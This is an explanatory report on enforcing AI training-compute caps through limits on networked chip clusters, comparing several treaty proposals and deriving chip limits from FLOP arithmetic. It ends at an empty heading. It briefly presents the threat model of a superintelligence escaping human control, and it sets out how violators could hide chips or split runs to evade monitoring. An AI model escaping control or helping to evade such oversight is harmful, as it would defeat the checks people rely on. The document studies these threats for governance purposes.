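# Limits on AI Chip Clusters as a Way to Enforce Training Caps

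## Why a cap on training needs a limit on chips

A training cap is a legal maximum on the total computation that a developer may use to train one AI model. A cluster limit is the largest amount of AI chip capacity that anyone may network or hold together without registration. Several proposals combine the two because outsiders cannot directly see how much computation went into a model, but inspectors can find and count chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the most detailed version, a draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. Their draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and allow clusters above the equivalent of 16 H100s,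 a data center chip from Nvidia, only in monitored facilities.

### Training, inference and the unit of the cap

Today's AI models are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights. A computer runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this across an enormous amount of text, images or other data. Developers usually follow this with post-training, which is further training that makes the model more useful or teaches it particular skills. Inference is using the finished model to produce answers from new inputs, with the weights fixed.

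A training run takes far more computation than a single answer does. But users ask for many answers, and Sastry, Heim and colleagues concluded in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that most AI computing already went to inference. They report that Amazon's cloud business put the share at 90 percent of its workload. Since the same chips can do both jobs, any limit on chips affects people who only want to run models as well as those who want to train them.

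Training caps count floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. The size of a training run is a total, measured in FLOP, while the speed of a chip or cluster is a rate, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The difference is like that between miles and miles per hour. People often confuse the two, partly because the word "compute" has several meanings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that it can mean computing resources in general, the speed of a processor, or the hardware itself.

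Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also required reports on clusters faster than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running continuously at that speed would reach 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days.

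### Why some people want a cap

Scher and colleagues want to prevent artificial superintelligence, by which they mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They expect that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods could escape human control and cause human extinction, and they would keep the halt in place for decades if the problem took that long to solve. They favor a cap on computation because a developer can estimate the FLOP of a training run before starting it. MIRI explains in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that it would rather limit what models can do, but that developers learn a model's abilities only after training it, and by then a dangerous model would exist.

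Some supporters of caps want to stop only general AI and still allow tools and narrow systems, such as software for medical diagnosis or self-driving cars. To accommodate this, the MIRI draft includes exemptions that could let approved narrow systems go over the cap. Another draft treaty, which Andrea Miotti helped write and which is presented in *an international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, also proposed a cap. Its main provision was a worldwide ban on training above a set amount of computation.

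The case for any such cap is disputed, and MIRI concedes several of the points against it. Nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train a superintelligence, or even an AI that can do AI research by itself. The proposed cap is below the computation used to train existing models that MIRI does not consider dangerous in the relevant sense, so it would forbid a good deal of harmless training to leave a safety margin. Scher and colleagues also list the loss of beneficial capabilities, costs to industry and financial markets, the loss of the American lead, and opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they consider the alternative worse, arguing that no other field would tolerate even a 10 percent chance of extinction. Someone who thinks the chance is far smaller, or that a pause would do little to reduce it, has no reason to accept the same drawbacks.

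Sastry and colleagues, who discuss controls on computing without endorsing any of them, caution that training computation is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, and that some specialized models could be dangerous at a scale too small for any cap to cover. They also observe that society rarely gives policymakers the power to set the pace of a whole technical field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which draws on evidence published before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities to escape human control, though they were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. It also found that recent gains had come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, which is a problem for a training cap. The MIRI draft sets a separate, lower maximum of 10²³ FLOP for post-training on models that predate the agreement,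 but it sets no comparable limit on inference. Scher and colleagues say that limiting inference would take more invasive controls.

### Why large runs need many linked chips

An AI chip is a processor suited to training or running AI models. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. According to USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a reference guide that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission keeps for Congress, a GPU's advantage over an ordinary processor is that it performs many calculations at the same time. Google's tensor processing unit, or TPU, is more specialized and is built mainly for the large matrix operations that make up a neural network. Scher and colleagues admit that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, which is one reason they measure capacity by speed. Their reference chip, the H100, performs about 990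 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, that is three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware.

A single H100 is far too slow to train a large model on its own. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. One H100 would need about 96 years to do that much arithmetic at its theoretical top speed, which no real training run sustains. Developers therefore spread the work over thousands of chips. Sastry and colleagues describe AI supercomputers with tens of thousands of chips, and give the example of an Amazon machine with 20,000 H100s that would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling.

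Chips training a model together must exchange data throughout the run. Usually each chip, or group of chips, processes its own share of the data and works out how it would change the weights. All of them must then pool those changes before the next step can begin, and a run has a very large number of steps. The biggest models also do not fit in one chip's memory, so chips must pass intermediate results to one another within a single step. If the links are slow, processors sit idle waiting for data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a data center with only slow connections between its groups of chips could use this to show that it is not doing a large training run, because the attempt would be highly inefficient. Newer methods that let separate groups exchange updates rarely have reduced the dependence on fast links, which is a problem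 for every proposal of this kind.

Inference is less demanding than training. Sastry and colleagues estimated that one running copy of a large model might need only a few dozen chips. Serving millions of users takes thousands of chips, but these can run many separate copies of the model that exchange little data.

### Why the total is hard to police

Suppose a law forbids training above 10²⁴ FLOP. To prove a breach, an inspector needs the total, which outsiders cannot observe directly. The developer can calculate it from the size of the model and the quantity of data, or from the number of chips, the hours they ran and how much of their capacity was used, but all of these figures are in the developer's own records. The finished model is a file of numbers that does not reveal how long the training took. Outsiders do estimate the computation behind published models when companies release enough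 detail, but a company that had broken the law would be very unlikely to release it. According to Sastry and colleagues, before the 2023 executive order only the companies knew the specifics of their largest runs, and the American government typically heard of a new model when the public did.

The obvious remedy would be a meter inside the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews several designs, including one that would halt a chip after a preset number of operations, but it cites an assessment that found no working prototypes of such mechanisms. The cheapest design would reuse the performance counters that chips already contain. It also offers the weakest protection against an owner who wants to cheat, because engineers made those counters for debugging and anyone who controls the chip's firmware (its built-in software) can access them.

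Chips are easier to control than the amount of computation used in training. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models at almost no cost, but a chip is in one place at a time, and whoever has it can keep others from using it. Large collections of chips also need big buildings and a great deal of electricity. The supply chain depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines TSMC needs for the most advanced ones. A government could in principle record chips as they leave the factory, track their sales and inspect them in person.

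Checking what chips are doing depends on first knowing which chips exist and where they are. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips keep occasional traces of their activity and that inspectors examine a random sample of the chips for signs of a forbidden run. The scheme fails if the developer has secretly bought other chips, since inspectors can sample only the chips they know exist. Scher and colleagues make the same point about remote monitoring, which an owner could probably evade if nobody knew where the chips were.

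Inspectors can find a data center without knowing what runs inside it. Sastry and colleagues note that most data centers also host work unrelated to AI, and that some could be underground or inside other industrial sites. Smaller clusters are also harder to monitor, and MIRI writes that clusters as small as its proposed limit probably cannot be monitored reliably.

### Speed multiplied by time

A limit on chips helps enforce a cap on FLOP because a training run's total computation equals its speed multiplied by its duration. If the law limits the speed of every unmonitored cluster, a run on one of them can exceed the cap only by lasting a very long time. The purpose, according to Scher and colleagues, is to make an illegally large run on unmonitored hardware too slow to be worth attempting. By MIRI's calculation, 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousand H100s at the same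 efficiency would take under twelve days.

So the rule makes the forbidden run slow but still possible. The developer would have to keep one run going for two years, when others with faster hardware could finish it in two weeks. MIRI adds that someone might notice a run of such unprecedented length. How much protection this gives depends on whether the speed limit holds. An owner who secretly adds chips, or trains one model across several small clusters, shortens the run in proportion to the useful speed gained.

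Better algorithms also change the calculation, because they make each FLOP worth more even though the 730 days stay the same. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, they reason, the cluster size that authorities must monitor would also have to fall threefold each year, until the rule covered ordinary consumer computers. Their draft therefore restricts research on AI algorithms as well as hardware, though they call restricting research controversial and normally a bad idea.

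### Three different rules about chips

"Limiting chips to 16" can mean any of three rules. One lets people buy as many chips as they like but forbids them to network more than a certain capacity into one system. Sastry and colleagues describe a technical form of this rule, in which chips communicate at full speed within an authorized group and only slowly with anything outside it. They present this as a more targeted measure than denying people chips.

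A limit on ownership counts all the chips that one person, company or country holds, wherever they are and whether or not they are connected. Export controls are similar, since they keep chips from whole countries regardless of what a particular buyer would do with them. An ownership limit prevents owners from avoiding the rule by spreading their chips across many small sites, but it also restricts owners whose chips never work together.

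A duty to register does not by itself forbid anyone from going above the threshold, but they must tell the authorities. Under the 2023 executive order, a company with a cluster above the threshold had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power, and could then keep using it.

Suppose a firm has 40 H100s, eight in each of five cities, with only ordinary internet connections between the cities. Under a networking limit of 16, the firm complies. Under an ownership limit of 16, it has 24 chips too many. Under a duty to register holdings above 16, it must register its chips but can keep all 40.

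The MIRI draft combines networking and registration. It counts chips that share a site or work together over a network, and it sets no separate limit on each owner's total. A set above the threshold is a covered chip cluster, which must be housed in a declared facility and monitored. Owners may keep smaller sets undeclared as long as they do not gather or link the chips into a larger set, move them between sites to evade monitoring, or use them for prohibited training.

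A license allows a data center that is declared and monitored to exceed the limit on networked chips. Such a site has already registered, as required, and a law that limits chip ownership would need to exempt it from that limit too, or no large site could exist. The training cap still applies. A licensed site with 100,000 chips may run existing models for millions of users, and under the MIRI draft it may train new ones with approval, but each training run must stay below the same 10²⁴ FLOP unless the treaty's technical body has granted one of the exemptions.

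## The limits that have been proposed and their numbers

Few plans for capping AI training say how many chips people could link together without oversight, and those that do disagree widely. Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16 H100-equivalents in the MIRI draft of November 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, suggested eight H100s in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published two months earlier. The first version of the treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the book's website and already uses 16. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, would begin close supervision at roughly 1,000 H100s. His proposal is in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*.

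Other plans emphasize reporting and registration. The draft treaty that Andrea Miotti helped write in 2023 would have governments report large concentrations of hardware, but it sets no size threshold. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released Plan A in July 2026. The plan would register the companies that make, buy and host AI chips, according to a blog post defending it, Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

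| Proposal | Training cap | Chip or cluster limit | What happens above it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's draft treaty, 2023 | 10²⁴ FLOP, with regulation from 10²¹ | "Large concentrations", no number | Governments report and verify the hardware | National governments, later an international agency |
| Keep the Future Human, 2025 | 10²⁷ FLOP, plus 10²⁰ FLOP/s for running a model | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, about 1,000 H100s | The cluster needs regular remote permission to work | A US agency, later an international one as well |
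| If Anyone Builds It, 2025 | 10²⁴ FLOP (online treaty) | 8 H100s (book), 16 (online treaty) | Monitoring | A new international agency |
| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | 10²⁴ FLOP, with approval from 10²² | 16 H100-equivalents | The chips go into a declared, monitored facility | National governments, under a US-China council |
| Plan A, July 2026, as Astral Codex Ten describes it | A ceiling that rises over time | Registration of makers, buyers and data centers | Inspections, and eventually a remote shutoff | The United States and China |

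### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues assume that the United States and China do not trust each other and that no agreement can work without both. The two countries would form an Executive Council, which could later admit others. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the thresholds, and either country could veto its decisions. Each government would enforce the rules on its own territory. The United States and China would also use their own intelligence services to check on everyone, including each other. Penalties would start with diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions. If those failed, members could use other means to disrupt a project working toward superintelligence.

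Developers may do training runs of up to 10²² FLOP without permission. For runs between 10²² FLOP and the ceiling of 10²⁴, their government must report the run in advance, including its code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must then both approve the run in writing. They check that the code uses only methods on an approved list, which is meant to keep developers from benefiting from algorithms invented in breach of the research ban.

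The draft would check compliance by tracking chips from manufacture to disposal. Governments would have 120 days to locate existing clusters above the limit and bring them into declared facilities. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data center, and a factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Owners could not destroy even broken chips without supervision, since someone might otherwise report working chips as scrap. Export controls would keep chips and chipmaking equipment from countries outside the agreement.

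MIRI estimates that a training run at the ceiling would cost around a million dollars. It expected the agreement to take one or two years to come into force, and part of the ceiling's safety margin allows for better algorithms in the meantime. MIRI still calls the ceiling a gamble. One commenter on its explanation thought that even 10²⁰ FLOP, about 27 hours on one H100, might be enough for a superintelligence. If so, no limit on clusters would help, and the commenter concluded that a plan should not depend on enforcing a limit that low.

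The version on the book's website has the same training ceiling and cluster limit as the November draft but governs them differently. It creates an International Superintelligence Agency, whose 15-member council could change the thresholds by majority vote. Under the November draft, the head of the technical body can lower the cluster limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both the United States and China accept it. Scher and colleagues defend the draft's smaller council as quicker to act and closer to the real distribution of power. That arrangement also lets either country block a tighter limit indefinitely.

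### Why 16

Scher and colleagues give four criteria for the cluster limit. One is that it should fit the training thresholds. A cluster of 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the ceiling. Another is that anything someone could train on such a cluster in a realistic time should be safe. They think this is probably true of 16 H100s as long as the ban on AI research holds. Their evidence is that models trained with about 10²² FLOP have so far appeared innocuous.

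Those considerations favor a low number, while the remaining two favor a higher one. The first is that the rule should leave hobbyists and consumers alone. Very few individuals own 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in mid-2025. The second is that authorities should be able to find the clusters the rule covers. Scher and colleagues think that authorities could easily find data centers with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. They admit that a limit of 16 will be hard to enforce and say they chose it partly because a lower one would be even harder.

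The criteria narrow the range but do not single out 16, since a limit of 12 or 24 would satisfy them about as well. H100s commonly come in servers of eight, so 16 would fill two servers, although Scher and colleagues do not give this as a reason.

The limit does more to enforce the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling than the lower thresholds. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that someone with 16 undeclared H100s could pass 10²² FLOP, where monitoring is supposed to begin, in little more than a week. At the same speed they would pass 10²³ FLOP, the draft's maximum for further training of older models, in 73 days. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. A 73-day illegal run could therefore start from a model already beyond what the agreement would let people train from scratch, so the two-year delay in reaching 10²⁴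 FLOP matters only for someone who starts without an existing model.

The draft notes that the limit may have to be lowered, possibly to eight H100-equivalents. This halving from 16 would double all these times. It would also require the authorities to look for even smaller clusters, when they would already struggle to find those just above 16.

### The eight-chip proposal

Yudkowsky and Soares answer critics of their proposed limit on a page of the book's website titled *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*. They agree that they are advocating this and that something would be lost if the law stopped individuals from owning more than "(say) eight unmonitored H100 GPUs from 2024."

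The proposal would let people own more than eight chips if an international authority monitored what they did with them, though some readers have taken it for a ban on owning a ninth. MIRI's limit of 16 works the same way, except that it counts chips that share a site or work together, while the website's limit counts the chips an individual owns. A person with ten H100s in each of two unconnected buildings would be over the website's limit but comply with the MIRI draft.

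Yudkowsky and Soares do not calculate the figure. They argue that if the limit is too low, a few people who could spend at least $270,000 on nine H100s will have trouble with interesting projects, whereas if it is too high, everyone dies. They therefore see no reason to find out exactly how large a data center can get before it becomes dangerous. A note to the online treaty describes eight as a "clearly-safe limit" and says that 16 is likely still safe for some time.

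The argument supports a low limit, but not eight in particular. It would justify four or one equally well, until the limit began to affect ordinary computers and lowering it further did more harm. It also assumes that a strict limit does little harm beyond some inconvenience. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, an essay on drastic responses to AI risk, disputes this. Its author accepts some export controls and some customer identity checks, but argues that the risks of a control grow with its severity and that drastic measures can themselves cause disaster. Anyone who agrees must estimate how likely catastrophe is both with a strict limit and without one. Yudkowsky and Soares can avoid that estimate only because they regard the harm from a strict limit as small.

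### Aguirre's larger clusters

Aguirre would cap training at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit and more than any model had used when he wrote. He would also limit a finished model to 10²⁰ FLOP/s while it runs, roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100s. He wants this second limit because he thinks the most capable systems need huge amounts of computation to run as well as to train.

The limit on how many chips anyone may link is a separate figure, given in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, where Aguirre sketches how a government could put his plan into effect. Chipmakers would have to build or update their products so that a cluster with fast connections and a speed of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s needs regular permission from a remote "governor". The governor would receive the cluster's requests to do more computation and data about its activity, and could stop the work by withholding permission. By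 default the company that sold the chips would be the governor, though several parties could share the role.

Measured in 16-bit arithmetic, Aguirre's limit of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s is about 63 times MIRI's. Much of the difference comes from their different aims. MIRI wants to keep new models less capable than the best models of 2025. Aguirre uses limits on computation mainly to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. For general AI that falls short of that, he relies on strict liability and safety regulation, because he doubts that a limit on computation would prevent it unless the limit were quite low. A cluster at his threshold would take about 32 years to reach his training ceiling, so the threshold is far lower than the ceiling alone would require. It fits much better with his proposal that developers register any run above 10²⁵ FLOP, which he estimates would take a cluster of this size several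 months.

The two plans also rest on different judgments about existing hardware. Aguirre says that the relevant chips already have the features needed for a first version of his controls, and that manufacturers could add many of the requirements through software and firmware updates. Only a few large companies would then have to cooperate. Scher and colleagues object to such proposals because an owner could refuse the update. They cite an estimate that controls able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and they know of no significant progress since then. For now, they see physical inspection at declared sites as the only feasible option short of destroying the chips. If they are right, Aguirre's governor would control only the clusters whose owners had agreed to it.

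Aguirre concedes that faster hardware would bring smaller and smaller clusters under his rule, and eventually single processors. He says it already takes only about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips to reach 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. He also expects privacy objections, and says that within one country the system would look a lot like nationalizing computation.

His essay also describes a more direct way to limit clusters, in which each chip carries a list of the other chips it may connect to. He does not say how long the list should be. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses a similar function and leaves it to regulators to decide whether the risks justify using it.

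### Plans built on reporting and registration

Miotti's draft treaty has the same ceiling as MIRI's, 10²⁴ FLOP, but it counts 32-bit operations, whereas MIRI's counts mainly in 16-bit equivalents. It is stricter about existing models. Governments would have to prohibit people from possessing or using any AI system above the ceiling, whereas the MIRI draft lets people keep running the ones they have. It is much vaguer about hardware. Each government would report how much advanced hardware it has in "large concentrations", which the draft does not define, and where, and would accept verification. The countries would meet at least once a year to review the ceiling and would negotiate the creation of an agency to enforce the treaty.

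In 2024 ControlAI, the campaign group that Miotti founded, published a broader plan called *A Narrow Path*. It aims to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years, build international institutions that can survive rivalry between states, and then work on AI that people can control. *Keep the Future Human* describes the plan as sending all development of the most advanced AI through a single international body and relying on outright prohibitions, whereas Aguirre prefers graduated restrictions. He also endorses *A Narrow Path* but thinks it would take even more political will than his own approach. Under such a plan, a limit on chips would have to keep every other developer well behind the one authorized body.

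Under Plan A, according to Astral Codex Ten, chip factories, their customers and the data centers that host the chips would have to register with the government and submit to inspections. Customers would also need permission to resell the chips. The chips would eventually carry software that lets either the United States or China halt them. Owners of ordinary phones and laptops would need no license. But if consumer hardware production seemed likely to reach about twice its present level, governments might have to cap production and let companies trade production permits, or require chips that cannot train AI. The cap would apply to the world's total supply, with no maximum for any one person.

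A news summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), reports a goal of tracking 98.5 percent of chips. Scher and colleagues argue against judging safety by a percentage, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. In a world with ten million H100s, the untracked 1.5 percent would be 150,000 chips. They might matter little if scattered in small groups, but a government that had hidden them in one place could exceed MIRI's training ceiling in a couple of hours, if it could keep them all running efficiently.

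### Laws and bills up to October 2026

No law or bill found up to early October 2026 limits how many AI chips anyone may own or network within a country, though news coverage could easily miss a bill in a state or a smaller national legislature. Governments have regulated models and exports, and proposed legislation would regulate access to cloud computing.

Rules about models take effect when training passes a certain size or cost. A commenter on MIRI's explanation of its thresholds notes that the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ in California's SB 53. These laws put duties on the developers of larger models but do not prohibit the training. An American bill of July 2026 would go further and let the Department of Homeland Security order a model throttled or shut down, with fines of up to $20 million a day (James, 2026, *Kill switches for most powerful AI models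 proposed by Bipartisan bill*). The bill applies to models that cost at least $100 million to train, regardless of how many chips the developer owns. That cost is about a hundred times MIRI's estimate for a run at its ceiling.

Some export rules limit the quantity of chips sold. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a more powerful relative of the H100, to China under certain conditions. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, by the policy institute IAPS, explains that exporters may sell China less than half as many of a given chip as they have sold in the United States. IAPS estimates that this could allow sales of up to 900,000 H200-equivalents. Astral Codex Ten lists other requirements, including identity checks on buyers and tests of the chips by an outside laboratory. The quota limits how many chips enter China but not how many a Chinese company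 may then connect.

A House committee voted 42 to 2 that month for a bill with two thresholds, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Chips above the lower threshold would need an export license, and exporters could not sell chips above the higher one to countries of concern. Both thresholds are based on the power of the chip, not the size of the order.

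The closest parallel to a cluster limit is an American export scheme, described in an account from Fudan University, that requires prior approval once a project buys more than 1,000 chips. But that approval is for a purchase from abroad. Such schemes can change quickly. Reuters' *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department withdrew a planned rule on worldwide AI chip exports in March 2026, about two weeks after sending a draft to other agencies.

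Export controls do not stop a foreign company from renting chips that stay in the United States. Two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act in June 2026 to address this. According to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), the bill would let cloud companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department when they suspect misuse by a foreign adversary. It would not limit how many chips those companies operate.

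The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required reporting of clusters above a certain size, but that threshold was more than 6,000 times MIRI's limit.

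## Turning a training cap into a number of chips

A training cap becomes a limit on chips by simple division. Let C be the cap in FLOP, r the top speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and u its utilization, the share of that speed that a real training run achieves. Let T be the longest time, in seconds, that a violator would keep the run going. The largest number of chips that cannot exceed the cap in that time is

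N = C / (r × u × T)

The treaty or law sets C, and engineers can measure r and u. T is the hardest input to defend because it is a judgment about how patient a violator would be.

### MIRI's 16 chips

Scher and colleagues do the calculation in the other direction, starting from 16 H100s and working out how long they would take. They assume that the violator trains in 8-bit arithmetic, which stores each number in 8 binary digits instead of 16. An H100 does about twice as many operations per second this way, roughly 1.98 × 10¹⁵. At 50 percent utilization the whole cluster manages

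16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

At that speed, the cluster reaches 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins under their draft, in about 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. The ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is a hundred times higher and takes 730 days to reach. Setting T to two years in the formula gives 16 chips again.

The two-year figure therefore follows from the choice of 16 chips, and the draft does not argue for it separately. Scher and colleagues call it "somewhat impractical" to reach the training ceiling with undeclared chips, but they do not explain why someone prepared to break the treaty would wait one year but not two, or two but not four.

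The choice of 8-bit arithmetic fits how the draft counts FLOP. A developer must count either the operations performed, in whatever format, or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. An 8-bit operation counts in full, so a developer cannot halve the official size of a run by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic. The cluster limit, however, measures chips by their 16-bit speed. A cluster of 16 H100s can therefore reach the ceiling in two years, while a cluster of older chips that also counts as 16 H100-equivalents but cannot train in 8 bits would take about four.

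Scher and colleagues describe 8-bit training at 50 percent utilization as "realistic but optimistic", meaning optimistic for the violator. This assumption is cautious for anyone setting a limit, because overestimating the violator's speed makes N smaller.

### Changing the inputs

The table shows how many H100s the formula allows when one input changes and the others stay as in MIRI's case.

| What changes | Cap (FLOP) | Arithmetic | Utilization | Time | H100s allowed |
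|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (MIRI's case) | 10²⁴ | 8-bit | 50% | 2 years | 16 |
| Arithmetic | 10²⁴ | 16-bit | 50% | 2 years | 32 |
| Utilization | 10²⁴ | 8-bit | 40% | 2 years | 20 |
| Time | 10²⁴ | 8-bit | 50% | 8.6 months | 45 |
| Time | 10²⁴ | 8-bit | 50% | 4.5 months | 85 |
| Cap | 10²⁵ | 8-bit | 50% | 2 years | 160 |
| Cap | 10²⁶ | 8-bit | 50% | 2 years | 1,600 |

Utilization matters least, because it varies little between real training runs. Meta achieved 38 to 43 percent when it trained Llama 3.1 on 16,000 H100s. At 40 percent, MIRI's 16 chips would need two and a half years instead of two. A cluster of two servers might do better than Meta's because it has far fewer chips to synchronize, but doubling the utilization MIRI assumes would require running the chips at their theoretical top speed.

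The number of chips is proportional to the cap. The caps of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP in the table match the thresholds in the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, though neither threshold limits the size of training runs. If they did, a government could leave clusters of 160 or 1,600 H100s unmonitored, and a violator using one would still need two years to reach the cap. For Aguirre's ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, the formula gives 16,000 chips, 16 times the cluster size at which he would begin supervision.

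The draft sets a lower cap of 10²³ FLOP on further training of older models. For a run of that size to take two years, the formula allows only 1.6 chips. A limit that permits ordinary eight-chip servers couldn't make the run take that long, so the draft needs another way to enforce this cap.

N counts every chip working on the run, wherever it is. The formula leaves out memory, which limits the size of the model a cluster can hold, but Scher and colleagues judge that speed matters more.

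### How long a training run is worth continuing

T is usually based on a calculation of when an ordinary AI company does better to wait than to start training now. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues made this calculation in *The longest training run* (2022), written for Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the computation, cost and hardware behind AI models. They found that a very long run is pointless when technology improves quickly, because someone who starts later with better chips will overtake it.

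In the simplest version, a developer has a fixed budget and a deadline D years away. Chips bought s years from now deliver H₀e^(gs) FLOP per dollar in each year of use, where H₀ is today's figure and g is the rate at which chips improve. They run until the deadline, so the total FLOP per dollar is

F(s) = H₀e^(gs) × (D − s)

Waiting increases the first factor and reduces the second. The total is greatest where its derivative is zero, which happens when g(D − s) = 1. The best run length, D − s, is therefore 1/g, regardless of the deadline.

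Sevilla and colleagues put g at 0.281 per year for hardware, so the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two and a half years. The best length for a run is then about 3.6 years. If the deadline is five years away and one unit is the computation done in a year on today's chips, starting at once yields 5 units, waiting about 17 months yields 5.3, and waiting four years yields 3.1.

Better algorithms and growing budgets are further reasons to wait. If both also grow exponentially, their rates simply add to the first:

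T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

Here g_H is the growth rate for hardware, g_S for software and g_I for spending. Each is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so a quantity that triples every year has a rate of 1.10. With the 2022 estimates for all three, the longest worthwhile run was 6.5 months. Sevilla and colleagues considered the software rate the biggest uncertainty. They took it from a study of image recognition and suspected some kinds of progress were faster.

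Later estimates differ mainly in whether they include spending growth. Epoch AI updated the hardware and software figures and got 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. It left out spending growth because a developer can add newly bought chips during a run and so has less reason to wait for a bigger budget. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) includes it, using yearly growth factors of 1.37 for hardware, 3 for software and 3.5 for spending, which give about 4.5 months. Under MIRI's cap, the formula allows about 45 chips with Epoch AI's figure and 85 with Rahman's.

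Neither figure would apply under a treaty that worked. If the treaty slows progress, a violator loses less by starting early, and a longer run becomes worthwhile. Scher and colleagues want to stop progress in AI algorithms and hardware completely. Rahman, who works at MIRI, corresponded with them about what to expect under their draft and considers a partial reduction more realistic. He assumes that hardware would still improve by 6 percent a year, software by 50 percent and spending by 3 percent. Converted to continuous rates, these add up to 0.493 a year, so T is about 740 days.

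This is only ten days longer than 16 H100s need to reach the ceiling under MIRI's assumptions. The agreement between the two figures does little to confirm the limit, because the growth rates are informed guesses from people who already favored 16, and small changes to them matter. If software improved by 25 percent a year under the treaty, the longest worthwhile run would last more than three years and the limit would have to be 10 chips. If software improved twofold every year, the limit could be 25. Even if Rahman's guesses are right, a limit of 16 leaves almost no margin, since a run to the ceiling would still be barely worth the violator's time.

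Rahman's figure of 740 days applies to a violator who trains across many sites and can add more as chips get cheaper or money comes in. A violator who uses one cluster below the limit can't speed up training with cheaper chips or a bigger budget, because the law caps the cluster's total speed. The only reason to wait would be better software. If software improves by 50 percent a year, T is about 900 days and the formula allows 13 chips.

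*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a 2023 paper from a mentorship program at Epoch AI, compared the calculation with records of past training runs. Only 95 of 746 records had enough information for most of the tests. The longest run lasted six months, which exceeded the shortest predicted maximum, by then revised to 5.4 months, but not the others. The records gave much less support to the explanation behind the maximums. Developers had trained on chips that were on average two and a half years out of date, getting about half the computation per dollar that the best available hardware offered. Longer runs did not generally use worse chips, which they would have if developers had been giving up better hardware to start early. Members of the open research group EleutherAI said that they and other researchers gave little thought to delaying a run for better hardware.

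The calculation is more useful as a rough ceiling than as a prediction. All the evidence for it comes from a period of rapid progress, and nobody has data on how long people would train under a halt. But some of the calculation's assumptions may fit a violator better than a company. Sevilla and colleagues point out that developers who rent chips should wait until just before the deadline and then use a great many at once. If all large data centers were monitored, someone hiding from inspectors could not do this, and would have to own the chips and use them for a long time.

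If progress stopped completely, even this limit on T would disappear. As the growth rates approach zero, 1/g grows without limit, because waiting no longer brings any advantage. Only the risk of discovery, the life of the chips and the length of the ban would then limit T. Scher and colleagues say that AI chips typically last a few years, but an owner could replace them as they failed. Over a 20-year ban, 16 H100s could do 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the training cap, so the formula would allow fewer than two chips.

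### The argument for 64 chips

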